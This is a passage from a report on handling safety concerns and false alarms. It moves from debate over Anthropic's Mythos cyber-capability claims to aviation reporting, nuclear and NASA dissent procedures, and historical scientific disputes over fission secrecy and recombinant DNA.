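Some commentators brought up GPT-2 straight away. RubicOnline listed Mythos's feats, then reminded readers that OpenAI had once called GPT-2 too dangerous. *Mythical monster* (2026) noted that far more powerful models had since appeared "without unleashing Armageddon", but conceded that Amodei might have a point this time. Most writers seem to have taken the GPT-2 episode as a reason to examine the new claim more closely, and few treated it as a refutation.

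Newport made a more detailed criticism in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, without mentioning GPT-2. He pointed out that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 serious flaws, and that Mythos had improved on its score in a standard security test only from 66.6 to 83.1 per cent. He also cited an experiment in which eight small, cheap models all detected one of the faults Anthropic had publicised. A reader replied that the experimenters had shown those models the faulty code, often with hints, whereas Mythos had to search whole programs. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, bet that the danger was probably smaller than Anthropic claimed, and referred readers to the security expert Heidy Khlaaf.

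Newport concluded that people should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone independent has verified them. He blamed a long series of alarming product launches, so if the companies have lost nearly all their credibility, GPT-2 can be only a small part of the reason.

The British government's AI Security Institute provided independent verification within days. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it reported that Mythos succeeded in 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

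The institute's simulated networks had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system. Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, modelled on industrial equipment. Willison (2026) thought the report supported Anthropic's claims about finding flaws. That seems fair, but the report did not confirm the wider fears about infrastructure that newspapers had taken from the announcement.

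Later tests made Mythos look less exceptional and the danger more real. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level and considered such abilities a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. Some people concluded from this that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that they had often been looking at results for an early version of Mythos, and that Anthropic's partners had received a much stronger one. A newer version later completed all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

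GPT-2 does not seem to have hurt Anthropic's credibility much with the people who could check its claims. Large companies joined the project, regulators took an interest, and a government institute tested the model. The events of 2019 may have made doubters quicker to assume the worst, but nobody can test this by rerunning the announcement without that history. A past false alarm probably does more damage when listeners have only the speaker's word, as they largely did with GPT-2 itself.

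### Three rules for penalties

The simplest rule is never to penalise anyone for raising a concern. This rule best protects people who raise concerns honestly, and no panel has to judge their motives. But it leaves the chemist harmed by a false alarm without a remedy, and it gives the rival who raises concerns in bad faith no reason to stop.

A second rule penalises only bad faith and recklessness, much as "just culture" does in aviation and medicine. Ordinary people seem to make a similar distinction. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41 per cent of respondents described a reasonable warning about something that then failed to happen, and 35 per cent described a warning that nobody should have given. Recklessness is easier to establish than bad faith, because colleagues can ask what the speaker could have checked and whether she checked it. Because a panel will often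 misjudge sincerity, it should reserve serious penalties such as dismissal for cases with clear evidence of fabrication or deliberate sabotage.

Under a third rule, colleagues give less weight to someone whose record is poor. To some extent, this is just learning. Suppose a researcher gives each of her warnings a 10 per cent chance of being right. Her colleagues think she is equally likely to be a good judge, whose warnings prove right one time in ten, or a bad one, whose warnings prove right one time in a thousand. After one unfounded warning, they should lower the chance that she is a good judge from 50 to 47 per cent, and after ten in a row, to 26 per cent. If she had claimed to be 90 per cent sure, and a good judge would have been right nine times in ten, a single unfounded warning should have lowered it to about 9 per cent.

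Colleagues who learn from one modest warning that proves wrong should hardly change their opinion of the person who gave it. If they treat her as a crank, most of what she suffers is a penalty, even if they call it learning. It is also a penalty if they stop inviting her to collaborate on work unrelated to risk, since a wrong guess about misuse is weak evidence about her skill in the laboratory. If they are really learning from errors, they will also think less of colleagues who confidently dismissed a danger that turned out to be real.

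Losing credibility hurts the speaker even when colleagues are only learning from the speaker's record, and it can keep an honest person quiet, as it does in Morris's model. It is therefore also a penalty as this report uses the term, but a justified one, because colleagues who ignored a poor record would waste time they could spend on better-founded concerns. The third rule works well alongside the second, with credibility falling gradually for those who are often wrong and formal penalties only for those who lie or do not care whether they are right.

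A poor record is a better reason to stop deferring to someone's concerns than to stop examining them. If the researcher in the example raised thirty unfounded concerns in a row, there would be only a 4 per cent chance that she was a good judge. The chance that her next warning was correct would still be about 0.5 per cent, more than twice the level that justified a day's examination in the earlier calculation. Her colleagues could sensibly decline to postpone anything on her word and still spend the day checking.

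## How professions take the penalty out of reporting

Pilots, nurses and nuclear engineers often notice a hazard before anyone is hurt, and the people who run airlines, hospitals and reactors need to hear about it. Since the 1970s, their professions have supplemented goodwill with rules about who receives a warning, who answers it, and what nobody may do to the person who gave it. Some of these rules have worked much better than others.

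### Telling NASA instead of the regulator

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain, and everyone on board died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this other airline told its own pilots about the incident but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

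The American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), started a reporting programme in the spring of 1975. On an early form, the FAA promised not to discipline people over incidents they reported within five days. But a pilot who filled it in was confessing to the organisation that could suspend his licence. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from reporting, so it asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA employed experts on human error in flight and had no power to punish pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

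Anyone can report a mistake or a hazard to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and the reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip of the form. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days, and one of them may telephone the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, sends it back and keeps no copy. The analysts delete anything that could identify the people involved and eventually destroy the original report. If the hazard is urgent, they alert whoever can fix it, and they put the most useful reports in a public database.

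The returned strip also protects the reporter if the FAA hears about the incident from somebody else. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still record that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she can prove that she reported to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incidents that reveal incompetence. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

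The FAA gave up very little by agreeing to this, since it would never have learned of many of these mistakes otherwise. In return, people began to report them. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. The monthly figure now generally exceeds 10,000, although it was 8,846 in February 2026. Pilots filed 69 per cent of that month's reports. The FAA says nobody has ever breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

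By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued about 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. A researcher who raised 280 concerns, only one of which led to action, would probably lose the goodwill of most colleagues. The ratio is workable at NASA because screening reports is a routine part of someone's job, and because the analysts keep no record of who sent the reports that led to no alert.

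These numbers show that people trust the system enough to use it, but they don't show how many accidents it has prevented, which NASA admits is unknowable. They also don't measure danger, since the number of reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded so many aircraft. The better evidence of the system's usefulness is that reports contributed to specific changes, such as the 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight.

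The system has some clear weaknesses. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify the reports, and it cannot correct a hazard itself. The system has also been understaffed. InvestigateWest once reported that analysts had time to process only a fifth of reports fully, and the system's director complained that its funding had been flat since 1997. Anonymity also limits feedback, because once NASA has returned the strip, it can no longer tell the reporter what came of her report. The system is therefore excellent at not penalising people, but it often cannot give them an answer, which is a large part of examining a concern.

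### The test for a just culture

The FAA forgives inadvertent violations and punishes deliberate ones. The British psychologist James Reason turned this distinction into a general principle in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), where he called it a just culture. He thought organisations that punish every error hear about few of them. But he rejected complete amnesty, because staff can see that a few of their colleagues are reckless and will not respect a system in which those colleagues go unpunished.

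Reason proposed a series of questions for judging somebody after an incident. Suppose a nurse has given a patient the wrong drug. Her managers ask whether she meant to cause harm, and then whether she was under the influence of alcohol or drugs. If she knowingly broke a rule, such as the one requiring a second nurse to check the label, they ask whether she could realistically have followed it. A nurse alone on a night shift could not have, so the fault would lie mainly with the hospital. If she broke no rule, they apply what Reason called the substitution test, which asks whether another nurse with similar training would have been likely to make the same mistake in the same situation. If so, blaming her achieves nothing. If not, they ask whether the hospital had trained her badly before they consider her negligent.

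In this procedure, managers see the incident report, and the reporter's protection is their promise to ask the questions in order. The promise is weaker than the one pilots get, because the managers know who the reporter is and the hospital may be partly at fault. They also know whether the patient died. The substitution test requires them to ignore the outcome, which outcome bias makes difficult. Sidney Dekker objects in *Just Culture* (2007) that people draw the line between error and recklessness rather than discover it, so it matters a great deal who draws it.

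The most striking evidence that such protection changes reporting comes from Danish air traffic control. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made incident reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. However, the same law made it an offence not to report, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the protection and how much from the fear of being penalised for not reporting.

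Hospitals have had less success. In the US government's survey of hospital staff, an average of 43 per cent of answers on whether staff feel that mistakes are held against them were favourable in 2007. The average was 47 per cent in 2018, although many hospitals had adopted just culture during that time. Edwards (2018), in *An Assessment of the Impact of Just Culture on Quality and Safety in US Hospitals*, found that most of the hospitals surveyed said they had adopted it, but saw little sign that it had reduced blame or improved care.

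Kaur and colleagues (2019) report more encouraging results in *Restorative just culture*. They studied Mersey Care, an English health trust that stopped asking which rule a staff member had broken and began asking who had been hurt and what they needed. Suspensions and dismissals fell, and reports of adverse events rose. But the study covered one organisation with no comparison group, and the trust's chief executive co-wrote the paper. The results suggest that staff wait to see what happens to the next person who makes a mistake before they trust a new policy.

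### Formal disagreement at a nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has a procedure for professional disagreements. These are closer to safety concerns in research, since nobody has made an obvious mistake and the question is whether the organisation is wrong. The NRC (2015) defines a differing professional opinion as a conscientious judgement that differs from an established staff view, an agency practice or a management decision.

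Employees at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) are supposed to talk to their supervisor first, and the NRC expects this to resolve most disagreements. They can also take the matter to a more senior manager. A reviewer can refuse to agree to a draft document and explain why in writing, which the NRC calls non-concurrence. Once the agency has settled its position, an employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion. If an official finds that the filing qualifies, a senior manager appoints a panel, normally of three people, including one from a list the filer proposes. The panel investigates and writes a report. The manager then makes a decision, which the filer can appeal.

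One case shows how long this takes. On 6 October 2008 an employee filed a challenge to how the agency was closing a long-running issue, the risk that debris could block a reactor's emergency cooling pumps after a pipe burst. An official accepted the filing that day. Leeds (2008) named the three members of the review panel on 4 November in *Ad Hoc Review Panel*. Papers released by the NRC (2010) show that the case was under appeal the following summer, nine months after the filing. Leeds ran the office responsible for reactors, and so chose the panel while also managing the staff whose work the filer was criticising.

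Delay matters most when the decision is short-lived. In December 2016 an emergency generator exploded during a test at Palo Verde, a nuclear plant in Arizona. The plant's licence let the reactor run for ten days without the generator, and the owner asked for 21 days and then 62. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes how the NRC agreed and some of its staff filed differing professional opinions. A review that takes many months can correct the agency's reasoning for next time, but it comes too late to affect 62 days of operation. In its latest directive, the NRC (2023) introduced a faster route and revised its time limits.

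In return for giving up her anonymity, the filer is entitled to a written answer from people who understand the subject, which the aviation system cannot guarantee. NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (1997) already aimed to protect filers from retaliation in any form and to recognise those whose contributions had helped the agency. But a 2018 internal study of reprisals found that some employees who had raised differing views thought their careers had suffered for it. This is hard to prove or disprove when the alleged reprisal is a slightly worse appraisal.

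The NRC has tried many times to repair its procedure for differing professional views and opinions. Its Office of the Inspector General published *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* in 2000, and a special panel then interviewed managers and people who had filed under the procedure about their experiences. When the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) gathered former commissioners, managers and staff to discuss the agency's culture, the agenda still included a session on improving the procedure.

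Few people use the formal routes. A chart published by the NRC shows no more than 25 non-concurrences in any year from 2007 to 2019, in an agency of several thousand people. Informal conversation may be settling nearly every disagreement, as the agency hopes, or people may be keeping quiet. We cannot tell which from the count alone, just as Edmondson could not judge hospital units by their recorded errors.

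### Calling for help without permission

Traditionally, a nurse who sees a hospital patient getting worse calls a junior doctor, who may call a more senior one, and the patient may have a cardiac arrest in the meantime. Since the 1990s, many hospitals have set up rapid response teams, usually made up of intensive-care staff, that any nurse can call directly. The hospital lists the signs that justify a call, such as a very fast heart rate or low blood pressure. The list normally includes the nurse's own worry about the patient, so a nurse can call without having to prove anything. The team comes within minutes, examines the patient, and is not supposed to criticise anyone for a false alarm.

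*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (Hillman and colleagues, 2005) reports the largest trial, which randomly assigned 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce such a team. Staff in these hospitals made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the other hospitals. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care was 5.31 per 1,000 with the teams and 5.86 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference may have been small partly because staff often did not call. Of the patients who showed a listed sign and later went to intensive care, the team had visited only 30 per cent beforehand.

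However, a trial across the wards of one English hospital found that deaths fell substantially after a similar team began work. Maharaj and colleagues (2015), in *Rapid response systems*, combined 29 studies and found 13 per cent fewer deaths among adult patients and 35 per cent fewer cardiac arrests. Most of these studies compared a hospital before and after introducing a team, so other improvements in care over the same years may explain part of the benefit.

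At one Australian teaching hospital, loyalty to the usual chain of command seems to have kept more nurses from calling the medical emergency team than fear of punishment did. *Nurses' attitudes to a medical emergency team service in a teaching hospital* (Jones et al., 2006) reports a survey of 351 nurses there. Only 2 per cent said they held back for fear of criticism of their care, and 10 per cent for fear of hearing that the patient wasn't ill enough. But 72 per cent said they would call the ward's own doctor before the team, although the hospital's rules required them to call the team. Some nurses may not have wanted to admit to fear in the questionnaire.

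Shearer and colleagues (2012) studied actual patients in *What stops hospital clinical staff from following protocols?* and found that staff failed to call the team for 42 per cent of those who met the criteria. Most of these staff had recognised that the patient qualified, and most were quite or very worried. In interviews, they gave mainly social and cultural reasons for not calling, such as believing that they and their colleagues had the situation under control. Removing the penalty for a false alarm therefore removed only one of the obstacles. A nurse who calls the team is also telling the ward's doctor that she thinks the patient needs more help than he can give, which is uncomfortable even when false alarms go unpunished.

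### Challenger and Columbia

NASA is better known for ignoring engineers' warnings than for protecting engineers at other organizations. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that the rubber seals in the boosters would stiffen in the cold, and they did not want to launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature for which they had flight experience. NASA's managers challenged the data, which were patchy. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. A seal failed, and all seven astronauts died. A presidential commission later found that the officials who gave the final approval had not known about the engineers' advice.

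In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch. Engineers made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit to see whether it was damaged. Managers did not pursue the requests, partly because they had not come through the proper channels and partly because foam had hit earlier shuttles without disaster. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email insisting that the damage could be grave but never sent it to the managers. *Columbia* broke up on its return, and again seven people died.

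Managers could overrule these engineers without dismissing them, because in both cases they treated the flight as safe unless the engineers could show otherwise. The engineers could not show this because they did not know whether the flight was safe, which was why they were asking for more time or more data. Researchers who raise safety concerns are usually in the same position, and their concerns will usually be rejected if they have to prove them before anyone will investigate.

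After the *Columbia* accident, NASA gave engineering and safety specialists a line of authority separate from each programme's managers, and it wrote a formal procedure for dissent. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it despite disagreeing, or ask for a review at a higher level. If they ask for a review, both sides write down the facts they agree on and their reasons for differing. The dispute can go as high as NASA's administrator.

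### Starliner

The procedure faced a hard test in the summer of 2024. Boeing's Starliner capsule launched on 5 June, carrying the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Sunita Williams to the International Space Station, and five of its thrusters failed as it approached. NASA and Boeing then argued for weeks about whether the astronauts should come home in it.

NASA's leaders knew the agency's history. Russ DeLoach, its head of safety, told reporters that August that he had been "hyper-focused" on preventing organisational silence. There were rumours of formal dissents, but according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?*, officials said there was no agreed plan for Starliner yet, so there was nothing to dissent from. On 24 August NASA's leaders decided to bring the capsule back empty, and they described the decision as unanimous. Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew programme, acknowledged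 tension in the room but said it had not been a yelling, screaming kind of meeting.

In February 2026 NASA published an investigation of Boeing's Starliner flight that drew on 66 interviews about how the organisation had worked. *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (Spaceflight Now, 2026) quotes one person who recalled, "There was yelling in meetings," and another who said, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed." Others told the investigators that input was filtered out if it did not fit the desired outcome. Many thought the programme's leaders had been ready to fly the astronauts home before anyone understood the thrusters.

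The old problem about proof had also returned. The Space Review's *We failed them* notes that some people felt NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The investigators, quoted in Roberto's *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (2026), say people thought the leaders had made up their minds before hearing everyone, and that this produced organisational silence. Roberto recognised the pattern from the *Columbia* accident, which he had studied with Edmondson.

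A right of formal dissent could not have prevented this kind of silence, because it applies only after a decision. By then, the people in the meetings had spent weeks learning which opinions were welcome. The witness stopped speaking up while the question was still open, when doubts would have been most useful but there was no form for recording them.

The investigation is limited as evidence because interviewees were remembering a bitter argument months later, and a few vivid quotations don't show how many of the 66 had gone quiet. The doubters also won, so although NASA's process in 2024 was slow and unpleasant, it did not repeat the failure of 1986. The investigators say it took intervention from outside the programme to get more data analysed before the final decision, so the separate lines of authority created after *Columbia* seem to have helped where informal discussion had failed.

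The outcome doesn't settle whether the doubters were right. Starliner landed safely, and the astronauts would probably have survived aboard it. But a different thruster failed during the descent, and the report found that losing its one remaining backup would have killed a crew. NASA has since classified the flight as a "Type A mishap", its most serious category, because the capsule lost manoeuvrability near the station and the financial damage was so large. *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'* (Wattles, 2026) reports that NASA had at first let the crew programme investigate itself.

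Boeing's channels for reporting safety problems on airliners did not create trust by themselves. An expert panel conducted more than 250 interviews at the company, and the FAA published the panel's findings in 2024. Employees, including some who checked aircraft on the regulator's behalf, doubted that the reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

### What research groups can borrow

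Pilots report to NASA partly because the FAA, which can punish them, has agreed not to. Most research has no equivalent of the FAA. A researcher who worries that her colleague's method is dangerous has usually broken no rule, so she has no use for immunity. She is afraid of losing friends, invitations and a good reference, and no official can waive those penalties. Anonymity would protect her better, but it works best in a large population, such as the many thousands of pilots who fly similar aircraft. In a group of eight, everyone will know who wrote the memo from the experiment it discusses.

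A university or professional society could still adopt something like the returned strip by having an independent office keep a dated copy of a researcher's written concern, so that nobody could later dispute what she had said or when. This would cost little, although the office would need to store the details securely if they could help somebody do harm.

Reason's substitution test assumes that competent people agree about what they should do, but in new research they often don't. Biologists and programmers have no standard for how worried to be about a method that nobody has used before. The test still works reasonably well if colleagues apply it to the person who raises a concern instead of to the work, by asking whether another competent researcher who had seen the same evidence might have thought it worth mentioning. Most honest concerns would pass this test even when they prove wrong.

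Warning signs are harder to choose for rare events. Hospitals know which signs should prompt a call to a rapid response team because their staff have watched many thousands of patients deteriorate. A research group may never have seen the disaster it fears, so it can only guess at the signs. It can at least agree on its guesses before an experiment begins, when nobody yet has a result to protect, and name someone outside the project whom anyone can call if one of the signs appears. If the group's members behave like the team of nurses and doctors, they will try their own supervisor first, so the group should also tell supervisors to make the call.

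The nuclear procedure probably transfers best, since it requires only a written question, a few competent people, and a deadline for their answer. It does not depend on a long record of accidents or an agreed standard. A research group would have to improve on the original by choosing reviewers who do not report to the head of the project, and by getting their answer before the paper appears. Such reviewers are hard to find in a small field where everyone is a collaborator or a rival.

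The person who leads the discussion can help without any formal procedure, by giving her own opinion last and asking what evidence would make the work look safe as well as what would make it look dangerous. According to the investigators, the leaders of the Starliner programme appeared to have chosen an answer before they had heard everyone, and after that some of their engineers saw little reason to speak.

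## How scientists have settled safety disagreements with colleagues

Scientists working on something new have no long record of accidents to guide them, and they have usually had to settle disagreements about danger among themselves. Five well-known disputes since 1939 show how differently they have done this.

| Concern | Who raised it | How colleagues answered | What settled it | People who proved wrong |
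|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results could help someone build a bomb (1939) | Leo Szilard | Most agreed to withhold papers, but a French group published | Wartime agreement to withhold papers | Kept their standing |
| An atomic bomb could ignite the air (1942) | Edward Teller | They did the calculation | Theory, then measurements | Teller won praise |
| Recombinant DNA could spread disease (1971) | Robert Pollack | Paul Berg put off an experiment, and later the field paused | Experiments and experience | Kept their standing |
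| Enhanced influenza could escape (2011) | Government advisers and other scientists | A year's pause, then rival camps | Nothing yet | Not known |
| Mirror-image bacteria could evade immunity (2024) | 38 scientists, some working towards them | Wide support, with a dispute about where to stop | Nothing yet | Not known |

### Szilard and the fission papers

In January 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, learned in New York that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them. He had worried for more than five years about a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. He feared Germany would use one to make a bomb, so he wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject.

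Szilard had already urged British physicists in 1935 to share dangerous results only with laboratories in a few countries, according to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976). They thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind, and they suspected him of wanting money because he had patented the idea. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, was no more receptive in 1939 and answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

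Fermi gave way in March, after the Columbia physicists had found that fission releases neutrons and Germany had invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. He still thought that scientists had a basic duty to publish, but he agreed to accept a majority vote and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the group's papers. Szilard's friends then won promises of support from physicists in Britain and Washington, and from Niels Bohr, who doubted that the plan would work. Under the plan, researchers would send papers to journals as usual and the journals would delay printing them, which protected the researchers' claims to their discoveries.

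The plan to withhold fission results still depended on Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris. Szilard had written to Joliot in February, but only to say that he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and the French published their discovery that fission releases neutrons. When they were finally asked by telegram to hold back further results, they called the proposal "very reasonable" but too late, because an American news service had already reported similar work. Szilard explained that the report was about a harmless side effect, but Joliot replied that he would publish.

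Weart gives several reasons for Joliot's decision. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and he and his collaborators thought a bomb was many years away. They feared that whoever published first would get the credit and the money for research on nuclear power. They also could not believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. Weart thinks they might have found the pact more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. Their next paper, which estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons, prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. By publishing, one group had ended the secrecy for all of them, as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

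By the summer of 1940, American physicists were withholding all their sensitive fission results, mainly because of the war. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory at Berkeley, wrote that he would have opposed the arrangement six months earlier. The plan also had a more respectable sponsor in Gregory Breit, a new member of the National Academy of Sciences. He set up a committee under the academy's research council and asked journal editors to send it papers on fission. The committee let harmless papers through and sent sensitive ones to a few people who needed them. Breit expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The government had left the physicists to organise this themselves.

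The physicists acted in time to keep at least one important result from Germany. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the result, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, eventually persuaded him. German scientists later measured carbon's neutron absorption incorrectly, gave up on carbon, and turned to deuterium, a form of hydrogen they never had enough of. Weart says publishing the result might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though a stronger claim would be hard to support.

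Fermi and Joliot had both underestimated the danger, and neither lost his standing for it. Fermi went on to lead the team that built the first reactor. Szilard worried more about younger colleagues. He proposed extra pay for physicists who had not yet made their names, because withholding a paper was a sacrifice they should be compensated for.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met at Berkeley to discuss the theory of atomic bombs. Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and fusing more nuclei until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer took the question seriously enough to cross the country by train to discuss it with his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, an expert on fusion, set out to calculate whether it could happen.

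A fire can spread through the air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain both the gain and the loss. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they can form magnesium and a helium nucleus and release up to 17.7 million electronvolts, a large amount for a single reaction. But the nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so they rarely get close enough to fuse. Some of the energy also passes to electrons, which emit it as X-rays that carry it away through the air without heating the next region.

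Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They divided the rate of energy loss by the rate of energy gain and called the result the safety factor. If it is above one, the fire goes out. Since nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, they deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed, for example, that every fusion released the maximum energy and that all of it stayed where it was produced. Even so, the lowest safety factor they found was about 1.6, at roughly a hundred billion degrees, tens of thousands of times hotter than a bomb makes the air. The report still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

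Experiments later provided that support. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure such reactions, without telling the experimenters why. The measurements showed that nitrogen fuses even less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed.

Teller suffered no penalty for raising the idea that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe called the idea "absolute nonsense", but said that Teller was quickly convinced of this and deserved much praise for giving the problem to Konopinski, who settled it in detail. Bethe did the calculation even though he "didn't believe it from the first minute" and would not have bothered Compton with it, according to a 1982 remark quoted in Nautilus. Fermi joked about the idea, and before the first test he offered to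 take bets on whether it would happen.

Compton was harder to reassure. He was one of the people who most needed a good answer, but Bethe told Horgan that Compton had not seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones, and that he remained worried. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the test only after calculating tiny odds of catastrophe, and people were still arguing about it in print in the 1970s. The physicists had also settled a question about everyone's survival without consulting anyone outside the project, which the secrecy of their work perhaps made unavoidable.

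### Pollack's telephone call

In the early 1970s, biologists were learning to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some laboratory animals. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, so that the bacteria would copy them.

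In June 1971 Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where Robert Pollack was leading a safety discussion. Pollack feared that the bacteria might carry a cancer-causing gene into people and telephoned Berg to ask him to stop. The Center for Genetics and Society quotes him as warning of "a real disaster" if one of the viruses in use turned out to cause human cancer.

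Berg "listened politely but saw no reason for alarm", according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*. He knew that many laboratory workers had handled SV40 without falling ill, and early batches of polio vaccine had contained it with no apparent harm. He also thought the experiment might help explain cancer. But he kept asking people about it, including virologists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. That winter he suspended the work, and he later assured Pollack that his laboratory would not copy SV40 in *E. coli*. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he held off because he could not be certain he and his staff were safe.

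According to the same account, Berg had never planned to put the DNA into bacteria. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, uses a 1977 interview with Mertz to show that she had planned to do so. Yi also questions the usual picture of Mertz as a student whose seniors took away her experiment. Mertz had followed debates on the ethics of genetic engineering as an undergraduate, and when she told Berg that she would not go on with the project, he still thought it was safe.

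Berg deferred to Pollack only on the step that worried Pollack, which was putting the DNA into *E. coli*. A colleague in the laboratory still joined SV40 to bacterial DNA in a test tube, and in 1972 Mertz found a much simpler way to join any two pieces of DNA that a certain enzyme can cut. She used it to make the molecules she had originally wanted. When someone at a meeting asked whether she had put them into *E. coli*, she said she had destroyed them because of the possible hazard.

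In January 1973 Berg brought virologists and other researchers to the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss the dangers of tumour viruses. He said that continuing without a serious effort to define the hazards was like playing Russian roulette with other people's health. Francis Black of Yale replied that safety measures would slow the search for a cure for cancer, and that even five or ten deaths "might be a small price" for the lives it would save. Around that time, Berg had his staff tested for antibodies to SV40 and found that all of them had been exposed to it, though none had fallen ill. The tests showed that Pollack had been right to doubt how well laboratories contained the virus, whether or not it harmed people.

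Berg's group lost opportunities by holding back. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, who worked down the corridor from Berg, and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco used Mertz's method to join DNA from bacteria and copy it in *E. coli*. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then worked with them to copy frog DNA without telling Berg, who was upset when he found out. Cohen and Boyer were named as the inventors on a valuable patent, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech. Berg shared the 1980 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his earlier work on recombinant DNA. Mertz, who might have been the first to copy a foreign gene in bacteria, took up other research in England.

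### The pause and the second Asilomar meeting

Boyer described the new technique at a conference in June 1973, and some of the younger scientists there were worried. The chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg for advice. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or adding genes from tumour viruses, until an international meeting could assess the risks. The signers included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA.

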